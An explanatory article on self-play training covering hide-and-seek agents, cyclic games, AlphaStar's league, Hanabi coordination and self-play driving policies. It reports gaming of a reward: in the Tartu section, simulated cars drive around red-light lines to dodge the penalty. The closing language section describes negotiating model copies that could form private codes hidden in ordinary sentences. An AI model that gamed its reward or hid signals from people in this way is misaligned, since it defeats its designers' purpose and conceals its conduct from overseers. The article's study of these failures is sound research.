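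In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had not thought of this strategy, which the rules allowed and which did not rely on faulty physics.

### The limits of the experiment

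How far the escalation went depended heavily on the game and the training setup. With varied rooms and walls, training reached all six stages. Without walls it reached four, or two if each side also had only one agent. Training with smaller batches of experience never reached the defence against ramps. Neither did training in which a second network, used to predict future rewards, received only what the agent could see instead of the whole scene.

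Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything more widely useful by training them further on each of five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with ones that started from random weights and with "curious" agents, previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind walls.

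On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from random weights and reached the same final score, even though their earlier training had included a great deal of shelter building. An agent from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for the agents to reuse them easily. Memory improved more clearly. On the task of locking a box and returning, an agent from the sixth stage did 20% better than one from the first.

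The researchers call the work a proof of concept. They think this version of the game is unlikely to produce more than the six stages, and note that the agents needed an enormous amount of experience to get through them.

The reward was also a poor guide to progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, a steady score could mean both teams are improving or neither is.

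### How an agent can keep winning without improving

Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum may keep repeating the same few problems. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the first copy plays rock and each new copy plays the best answer to the one before it, so the next three play paper, scissors and then rock again. Each new copy wins every round against its predecessor, so the training record shows only wins. But the third copy loses every round to the first, and the fourth is identical to the first, so training can continue forever without producing a better player.

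Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identify the assumption that fails here. In what they call a transitive game, every agent has a rating *f*, and the result φ of agent *v* playing agent *w* is the difference between their ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, if each new copy of an agent beats the one before it, the ratings keep rising and the newest copy beats all the others. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent's losses to some opponents exactly offset its wins against others, so beating the latest copy is not evidence of overall strength. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which the players have equal roles and one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

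It is hard to tell from a handful of agents whether a strategy is stronger overall or part of a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was stronger, and would discover the cycle only when somebody played scissors.

#### Answering the average of past play

In fictitious play, each new copy plays the best response to the average strategy of all earlier copies. Suppose again that the first copy plays rock, and that when two moves are equally good, the new copy plays the one earlier copies have used less.

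| Copies so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 96 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

The values in the last column are for an opponent that faces a copy picked at random from the pool. After three copies, for instance, the opponent's best answer is scissors, which beats paper two times in three and loses to rock one time in three, for an average of 0.33. As the pool grows, the shares of rock, paper and scissors each approach one third, which is the Nash equilibrium, and exploitability falls towards zero.

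However, only the average of the copies becomes safe. Each copy still plays a single option, so an opponent facing only the 96th copy could beat it every time. To play safely, a program has to pick a copy at random from the whole pool or train one network to reproduce the average.

A mix that is only close to the equilibrium still loses to some opponents. An agent that plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, loses 40% of its rounds and wins 30% against an opponent who always plays paper. It therefore loses an average of 0.1 points a round, or about 100 points over 1,000 rounds.

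Always playing paper beats this agent, even though it is a bad strategy in general because anyone who notices it can win every round with scissors. An opponent can therefore exploit a small imbalance in a much better player without being good at the game.

### Why there may be fewer cycles among strong players

Most games that people enjoy have both levels of skill and styles that counter each other. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in these games form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles have different strengths and weaknesses, and narrows again towards the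 top, where results depend less on style.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. In their construction for Go, each player first places stones on one half of the board to encode which strategy it is using. Each player then reads the other's code and looks up the winner in a shared table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No one would play Go like this, and the proof doesn't show that the top is narrow.

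The evidence for the whole shape comes from experiments. For games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents by varying how far each looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. The results fitted the spinning top for these games, but not for Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields, or for a toy version of poker. In Blotto, the cycles became larger as play improved, because a strong player has to mix many plans unpredictably. The account seems to suit board games better than games of bluff and concealment.

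The researchers also report the shape for StarCraft II, using the agents from AlphaStar's training. They acknowledge that the result describes those agents and not necessarily the game itself.

#### How large the pool has to be

The width of the top suggests how many opponents an agent needs. Consider a simplified game in which strategies form layers. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and strategies within a layer may beat each other in cycles. Suppose a new agent must beat every strategy in a pool. If the pool contains all 50 strategies of one layer, the agent must come from a higher layer, because no strategy can beat itself. If the pool contains only ten of the 50, the agent might come from the same layer, and training could go round in a circle. For a higher layer with only five strategies, a pool of those five is enough.

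Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their sampled games. They started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled in every real game. Larger pools became stronger before they got stuck, and above a critical size, training found the best strategy in almost every case. Training needed only one opponent in a purely transitive game but failed at every pool size in a purely cyclic one.

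A program that looks ahead with a search, or begins by imitating people, probably starts above the widest part and can manage with fewer opponents. This may partly explain why AlphaZero did well playing against only its latest copy. But designers can't calculate in advance how many opponents they need, because measuring the width of a large game requires exploring practically all of it. A narrow top also doesn't rule out cycles among the strongest players, and even superhuman Go programs have lost to adversarial policies.

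### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has many strategies that counter one another, since each kind of unit is strong against some kinds and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even training against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents for the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why an even mixture is inefficient in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The agent spends many games on old opponents that it almost always beats. It can also ignore a rare opponent that has found a serious weakness in its play and still have a good average result.

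Their remedy was to choose difficult opponents more often. An agent *A* meets a past player *B* from the set *𝒞* with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where *p* determines how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose that *p* is 1 and the agent beats three past players 95%, 70% and 50% of the time. It then plays them in about 6%, 35% and 59% of these games, instead of a third each.

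The league trained twelve agents at once. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, or factions. In 35% of their games they played the latest main agents, and in 50% they played past members of the league chosen by the formula. To counter forgetting, they spent the remaining 15% playing earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past exploiters, or the latest main agents if there were none.

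The other nine agents were exploiters. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their current weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. An exploiter can help by attacking one weakness, so it doesn't need to be good against opponents in general. When a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the program stored a copy in the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network that imitated human players. It could then look for a different weakness.

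After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues searched it for cycles of three in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the agents in training, so they would appear in most groups of three anyway, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. Both results suggest that the main agents were improving instead of cycling through the same strategies.

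In a smaller test without exploiters, agents trained only against their latest copy earned a high rating but were more likely to lose to some past version. An agent can apparently become strong on average while forgetting how to beat earlier versions.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The league only partly explains this ranking, because the agents had first learned from 971,000 human games and continued to receive a penalty for departing from human play, which Vinyals and colleagues consider critical. The agents also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some weaknesses.

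A league on this scale is difficult to copy. *TStarBot-X* reports that, on a smaller computing budget, giving exploiters as much training as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per round. When the rounds were shortened, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training went on.

### Choosing among past copies

Most projects instead keep a pool of the agent's past copies and decide how often to train against each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* and similar work describe a trade-off involved in any rule for making this choice.

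Old copies of the agent preserve variety, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that many are too weak to teach it much. Recent copies are stronger but tend to play alike. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) balances the two with a single setting, the fixed probability that the agent plays its latest copy. Otherwise, the agent plays an older copy chosen uniformly at random.

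Results differ on how to balance recent and older copies as training opponents. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton project, agents that mostly met recent copies stopped improving after about 3 million time steps. The developers attribute this to overfitting to a narrow style, and they switched to a broader mix of past copies. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports the opposite result for a card game. An agent trained against its current copy won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6% for an agent trained against past copies. The paper's explanation is that old copies make mistakes the agent already knows how to punish. But scripted opponents do not search for weaknesses, so this test could easily miss the kind of forgetting that Vinyals and colleagues found.

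Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, compared three rules for choosing an agent's training opponents from a pool of its copies. The agents played Klask, a fast table game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board. The researchers' preferred rule makes each copy 0.9 times as likely to be chosen as the next newer one, so in a large pool the newest copy supplies about 10% of the opponents and the newest seven about half. Choosing evenly from the pool produced agents of comparable ability. Training only against the best opponent in the pool was unstable, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety. They give no figures for this comparison, so it supports keeping some variety but can't show whether favouring recent copies helps.

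The copies in such a pool all descend from the same agent, however, so they may share its habits and never punish them. Some projects add opponents with a different history, which can reveal those habits. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent drew 75% of its opponents from its own past and the rest from a fixed group of 20. Four of those had learned only to drive fast laps and ignored other racers, and the other sixteen came from separate training runs. Falco, an air-combat agent, trained with a league of 102.

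## Conventions learned among copies, and what happens among people

In a contest, a habit that an agent shares with its copies is harmless until an opponent learns to exploit it. In a cooperative task, the agent may succeed only because its partners share the habit, which stops working when the agent meets someone who doesn't have it.

### Why equilibrium play stops being safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which Nash equilibrium training finds. Suppose one training run finds the pair of strategies (*a*, *b*) and another finds (*a*′, *b*′). The first letter is player 1's strategy, and *u* is player 1's payoff. Player 2 cannot lower *u* by switching from *b* to *b*′, and player 1 cannot raise it by switching from *a*′ to *a*. Therefore

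$$u(a,b) \le u(a,b') \le u(a',b')$$

The same argument with the two runs swapped gives

$$u(a',b') \le u(a',b) \le u(a,b)$$

so all four payoffs are equal. Player 1 from one run can meet player 2 from the other, and neither does worse than before.

This proof fails when the players' interests are not opposed. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver keeps to their own left or right. Each cell gives the two drivers' rewards:

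| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 (crash) |
| **Car keeps right** | 0, 0 (crash) | 1, 1 |

When two agents pass each other, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Each is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate. Suppose the current policy keeps right with probability *p*. Against its own copy, keeping right gets an average reward of *p* and keeping left gets 1 − *p*. If *p* is slightly above one half, training makes keeping right more likely, which raises its average reward further. Chance events in the first few games therefore decide which side the agent ends up on.

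Every run produces an agent that never crashes into its own copy. But two agents from separate runs have a 50% chance of having settled on different sides, in which case they crash every time they meet. This mismatch doesn't show up in the training record, because each agent earns the maximum reward and plays a Nash equilibrium. Longer training would only make each agent choose its side more consistently. People already have a convention, so an agent that settled on the other side would crash into all of them.

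The ultimatum game shows a different problem, in which people don't play the equilibrium at all. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. An agent whose reward is money maximizes it by accepting any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. Once its copies have learned this, the agent does best by offering $1 and keeping $9.

People often refuse such offers because they find them unfair. Suppose they accept an offer of $1 only 20% of the time but accept $4 in 95% of cases. Offering $1 then earns an average of 0.2 × $9 = $1.80, while offering $4 earns 0.95 × $6 = $5.70. The agent trained by self-play would lose more than two thirds of what it could have earned. (The game has other equilibria, such as one where the second player refuses anything under half. But refusing costs money whenever a low offer does arrive, so training tends to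 remove the habit.)

### Hanabi and partners never met in training

Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from their partners about colour or rank. The team loses one of its few lives when someone plays a wrong card.

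Agents trained by self-play achieve superhuman scores in Hanabi, partly by inventing codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. Suppose "blue" came to mean "discard the leftmost card" in a second training run. If agents from the two runs played together, the first would hint "blue" to get a useful card played, and the second would discard it.

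Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such codes "handshakes" and note that they don't work with independently trained agents or with people. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a partner one has never practised with. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) traces many of the failures to symmetry. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so blue is no better than red as a signal for the leftmost card. Each training run settles on a colour by chance, as the cars settled on a side.

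#### Other-play

Other-play is a remedy that changes what training maximises. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the simulator randomly relabels the copy's view of the game and its actions:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\right]$$

Here *J* is the average score of the pair, Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules unchanged, and φ(π) is the copy after relabelling. In Hanabi, a relabelling swaps the colours. If the agent uses "blue" as a code, its partner uses the same colour in only a fifth of the relabellings, so the code stops improving the score and training removes it. A literal hint about which cards are blue still works, because the relabelling changes the cards and the hints together.

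Other-play cannot solve the driving game above. If the policy keeps right with probability *p* and the simulator swaps left and right for the copy half the time, the average reward is

$$\tfrac12\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]+\tfrac12\left[2p(1-p)\right]=\tfrac12$$

for every value of *p*. Two strangers with no other information can't do better than chance. Other-play helps only if there is an option that doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose that both cars can also stop and creep past each other, which pays 0.8 if both do it and nothing if only one does. Other-play chooses this option, since 0.8 is better than 0.5. Ordinary self-play chooses a side of the road and earns 1 with its own copy, but only 0.5 on average with an agent from another run.

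*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that agents trained in this way play Hanabi better with unfamiliar partners, both other programs and people. However, the designers must supply the list of symmetries. This is easy for a game with five interchangeable colours, but Cui and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of an arbitrary environment is computationally hard.

Their own alternative, k-level reasoning, needs no such list. It trains a series of policies at the same time, each learning to play with the one a level below. In Hanabi it was competitive with other methods, including when paired with a program built to imitate human play.

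Another method, off-belief learning, targets the codes more directly. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) explains that the agent chooses its actions as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had taken all the earlier actions. A random player's hint about blue cards reveals only which cards are blue, not what to do with them, so no private code can form at this first level.

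#### Overcooked

Experiments with the cooking game Overcooked show that symmetry is only part of the problem. In the game, two players share a cramped kitchen and must prepare and deliver soups without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested several kinds of agents in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a program that imitated people, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with such a program. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

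Relabelling would not have fixed this. A person may take an indirect route, pause or carry the wrong ingredient, and an agent that has only trained with efficient copies of itself has never had to handle this. The researchers found that the better agents gained mainly by adapting to what the person was doing.

### Gigaflow: driving without human examples

Drivers compete for space but must also share expectations. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

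The largest published experiment in self-play driving used Gigaflow, a simulator and training system developed at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, without any human driving data. Training took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000.

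Up to 150 road users share each simulated town, and one network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. To stop them from behaving alike, the simulator gives each agent its own size, destination and reward weights. The penalty for a collision may be large for one driver and close to zero for another, and a few agents drive against the traffic. Each agent can observe only its own settings. The simulator also occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and causes up to 10% to brake sharply at random moments. The designers wanted a defensive driver that can stay safe without other people's cooperation.

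Gigaflow used no human driving data, but people wrote some driving conventions into its reward. The reward favours driving in a lane's designated direction and near its centre, and penalises crossing the line at a red light. The policy therefore did not work out by itself that it should keep to the correct side of the road. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms.

The agents learned to negotiate with each other. They merged in turn, made left turns across traffic and found ways around blocked roads. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars into one. After 5 billion training steps, cars in the lane farthest from the opening usually failed to merge, but after 100 billion steps every car got through.

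#### Benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. Each score is out of 100, and each earlier system was trained or designed for the benchmark it was scored on.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (traffic that reacts) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
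| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The team devised the Waymax score, which combines progress, collisions and leaving the road. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the team judged that it was at fault in five of them and could have avoided those five.

The paper overstates the evidence when it describes the policy as driving among human drivers. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes begin from recordings of real traffic, but a simple rule called the Intelligent Driver Model then controls the other cars, mainly by adjusting their speed to the gap ahead. CARLA's traffic also follows programmed rules. The tests show that the policy can cope with drivers other than its own copies, but not how it copes with a person who waves it through, hesitates or expects it to give way.

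#### The 17.5 years between incidents

In a separate test, Gigaflow's cars drove an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, before colliding or leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, or as little as 24,800 km per crash by a broader count in San Francisco.

The comparison favors Gigaflow because the test was much easier than either training or real driving. All 50 cars in each world used the same policy, with settings that prioritized safety. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and let the policy decide 15 times a second, compared with about three times a second in training. It also made each car perceive itself as 10 cm larger on every side, which added a safety margin. The result is good evidence that the policy is consistent with itself over very long distances,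 just as two cars that both keep left in the driving game above would never crash.

Gigaflow's driving resembles human driving in some ways. It scored 0.62 on a benchmark that compares simulated movements with recorded ones. Recorded human driving scored 0.72, the best imitation system listed scored 0.66, and a policy that left every car parked scored 0.50. Gigaflow's choice of speed was among its least human features, scoring 0.26 when most of the imitation systems scored above 0.40.

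### What went wrong on the Tartu map

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to apply Gigaflow's approach to Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it on a real vehicle. They trained two kinds of network on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The better one, a Transformer, scored 29 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow had scored 93. On Waymax it scored 96.4, closer to Gigaflow's 99.2.

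The two projects differ too much for this gap to count as a failed replication. The Tartu networks had about 600,000 weights, a tenth of Gigaflow's number, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, which the Tartu policies had never seen. Larger networks made little difference in early Tartu tests, so size alone may not explain the gap. Sisask and colleagues' most useful contribution is their close examination of how the policy behaves.

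#### Who gives way

Sisask and colleagues set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a stop line, which in Tartu usually means the driver must give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in only 41%.

The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test. The outcome changed in only one of 63 situations, so the cars were apparently deciding who went first by some other means, perhaps speed or position. The reward included no penalty for crossing the lines, so the agents had no reason to learn the human rule as long as they had a rule of their own. A person on the main road would expect the Tartu car to wait, but in most of these situations it would not.

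The policy was also inconsistent at crosswalks. It stopped in 39% of the 64 situations where a pedestrian was waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and in front in 15%. Driving behind a pedestrian may avoid a collision but could still alarm them. No part of the reward dealt specifically with pedestrians.

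Some ordinary behaviour did emerge. In 127 of 128 situations where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed to the correct lane, although before left turns it often waited until the last one to three seconds.

#### Relying on the other driver

A policy that has always met cooperative copies may rely on other cars to help avoid a crash. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car when another was approaching. The policy's car and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved, and the policy remained stuck. If the other car had been driven by a copy, one of the two would probably have given way. Sisask and colleagues list this reliance on cooperation among the likely reasons for their lower scores.

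Their training data show how much safety depends on both drivers. As in Gigaflow, each agent had its own collision penalty, from 0 to 1. Agents with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such an agent. When one driver had a low penalty, the other driver's penalty made little difference.

#### Driving around the red light

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that satisfies its definition but not its purpose. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward for crossing the line when the line is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove around the line and continued through the junction without a penalty.

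Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this trick in about 16% of them. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counted as a violation and the training simulator did not. The researchers suggest penalising any car that drives through a junction on red, whichever lane it uses. Gigaflow seems to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way but had very few violations, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

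The researchers had already fixed another loophole. In early experiments the cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible in reality, so they limited the grip of the tyres, which made a car run wide if it entered a bend too fast. They also varied the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, a form of domain randomisation. Without that variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

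### Does driving need self-play?

If the test traffic follows simple rules, an agent may do just as well by training with simple traffic as by self-play. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, compares the two. In one version, the policy controlled a single car during training, while the surrounding vehicles either repeated recorded movements or followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In the self-play version, it also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles.

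The single-car policy averaged 93.01 across six nuPlan tests, and the best self-play policy averaged 93.11. Three other self-play versions, trained with extra disturbances, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. The team concludes that self-play gave no consistent advantage. The comparison isn't exact, since the self-play runs had twice as many updates but a quarter as many simulated worlds per update.

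The Xiaomi team attributes the result to the benchmark. Its background cars follow fixed rules or recordings, so handling a more natural negotiation does not raise a policy's score. The team still chose self-play for the version it put on a small fleet of real vehicles, and shows it driving on a crowded city road. The team reports no accident or intervention rates for the fleet, so this choice reflects its judgement more than any published measurement.

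In another of its experiments, adding a penalty for running red lights cut the rate of violations from 3.9% to 2.0% but made all six benchmark scores worse, because nuPlan's scoring doesn't include red-light violations. A higher score can therefore accompany driving that other road users would consider worse.

### Adding a little human driving

An agent can learn human conventions more directly from examples of how people drive. Pure imitation requires a lot of data, and small errors can lead the agent into situations that the data don't cover. Human-regularised self-play, which also produced the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, trains the agent mainly by self-play and uses human data only to keep its behaviour close to people's.

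Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network τ, called the anchor, to predict what a human driver would do. They then froze it and trained a policy π from scratch by self-play, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss for proximal policy optimisation. The second penalises the policy for choosing actions *a* with different probabilities from the anchor's, and is weighted by λ as it was for Diplodocus. The average is over the observations *o* that the policy itself encounters, so the anchor can guide it in situations that no human driver in the data faced.

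Suppose that people at a junction wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. The sum is then 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4, or about 0.83. In the driving game, even a small penalty of this kind would be enough to make the policy keep to the side people use, because keeping left and keeping right otherwise earn the same reward.

#### HR-PPO

An early version for driving, HR-PPO, used 30 minutes of imperfect human demonstrations. According to its project page, the agents reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time, while driving more like people. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) compares ten training runs with the penalty and ten without it on 50 traffic scenes. Agents trained with the penalty reached fewer of their goals (91.1% instead of 93.6%), collided more often (5.0% instead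 of 3.3%), and left the road more often (5.1% instead of 3.5%).

The simulator was slow, so the researchers could train on only 140 million steps of experience in 200 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues, two of whom also developed HR-PPO, give this as a reason for revisiting the idea with 20 billion steps.

#### Thirty minutes of data and 63 years of self-play

In the 2026 experiments, the reward was only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so any improvement in human-like driving had to come from the anchor. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes kept out of training. In each scene, a policy controlled one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements.

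| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the policy left the road more than twice as often. The overall success rate hardly changed. With only ten minutes of data, the overall result got worse.

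The remaining collisions were also milder. With human data, 2.0% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23.3% without it. The policy trained with human data kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more often at junctions. It also took longer, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards, which encourages rushing, while most people are content to arrive on time.

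Thirty minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 on the human-likeness benchmark that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, and more data didn't raise it further. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving was more lifelike, at 0.755, but it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions and reached its goal safely in only 65% of scenes.

The main weakness of these tests is that recorded drivers cannot react. If the policy pauses where the original driver went ahead, the car behind may drive into it, so the researchers count at-fault collisions separately. They also trained some agents directly against recorded traffic. These agents had the lowest at-fault collision rate in that traffic, 0.2–0.3%, but their rate was 0.8–1.2% among their own copies. A good result against recordings may therefore partly reflect familiarity with traffic that never responds. In the 200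 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Nobody has yet tested these policies with live drivers.

#### SPACeR

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger model of human driving as the reference. This model observes the whole scene, while the self-play policy observes only its surroundings. For each action the policy takes, it receives an extra reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the reference model gives that action. It also receives a penalty when its probabilities across all possible actions differ from the reference model's.

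The penalty averages over the policy's actions instead of the human model's, so it is largest when the policy does things that people almost never do. The version used by Cornelisse and colleagues is largest when the policy almost never does things that people commonly do. Chang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the penalty. The extra reward alone made the policy less varied, because it pushed the policy towards the most common action even where people do several things.

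SPACeR scored 0.741 for human likeness, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for the team's own version of HR-PPO. Its predicted paths differed from the recorded ones by an average of 4.1 metres, instead of 12.7. The gain in human likeness was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, from 0.648 to 0.729.

The main drawback is that the reference model must first be trained on a large collection of human driving. Each self-play run then took one to two days. The reference model does not have to be very good, though. With a small one that scored only 0.64, the policy still reached 0.73. The finished policy has only about 65,000 weights and runs roughly ten times as fast as the imitation systems, which makes it useful for filling a simulator with believable traffic.

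Chang and colleagues also describe a flaw in the measure of likeness to human driving. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a car park, and SPACeR's car received a low score for continuing safely along the road. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy scores better by repeating the apparent collision. Gains of a few hundredths on this scale are therefore only rough evidence that people would find an agent easier to drive with.

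### When the convention is a language

Words are also conventions. The sound of "cat" has no connection to the animal, and two programs that learned to communicate from scratch could just as well use the number 0. If their reward depends only on whether they complete a task together, they earn as much with a private code as with English.

Unlike the cars on the narrow road, a language model starts with human conventions because it learns from human text, but self-play can still move it away from them. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate over books and hats, and the reward is the value of the final deal. If one copy happens to repeat a word to show that it wants an item badly, and the other responds usefully, training makes both the signal and the response more likely. Each change is small, and the copies still understand each other because they change together. A person who joined later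 would find the messages odd or misleading.

In *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues found that when they updated both negotiating agents during reinforcement learning, the agents' language diverged from human language. They kept one agent fixed, as a model trained on human dialogues, so that the other had to remain understandable to it.

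The penalty used for driving also works here, with a model of human text as the anchor. The compromise is similar, since a strong penalty preserves ordinary English but also discourages unusual wording that might be more effective. The penalty may also fail to prevent a code made of normal sentences. For example, two copies could learn to use "Thanks for getting back to me" to signal that they will accept a lower price, and every message would still look like something a person would write.

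## The sim-to-real gap

An agent that has learned human conventions can still crash a real car if the brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones did. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in its simulator and how it performs in the real world:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here *J* is the average score of the policy π. A drone that completes 98% of its laps in simulation and 80% in a real hall has a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap matters most for machines that are dangerous when they fail, such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter flown by AI agents trained in simulation.

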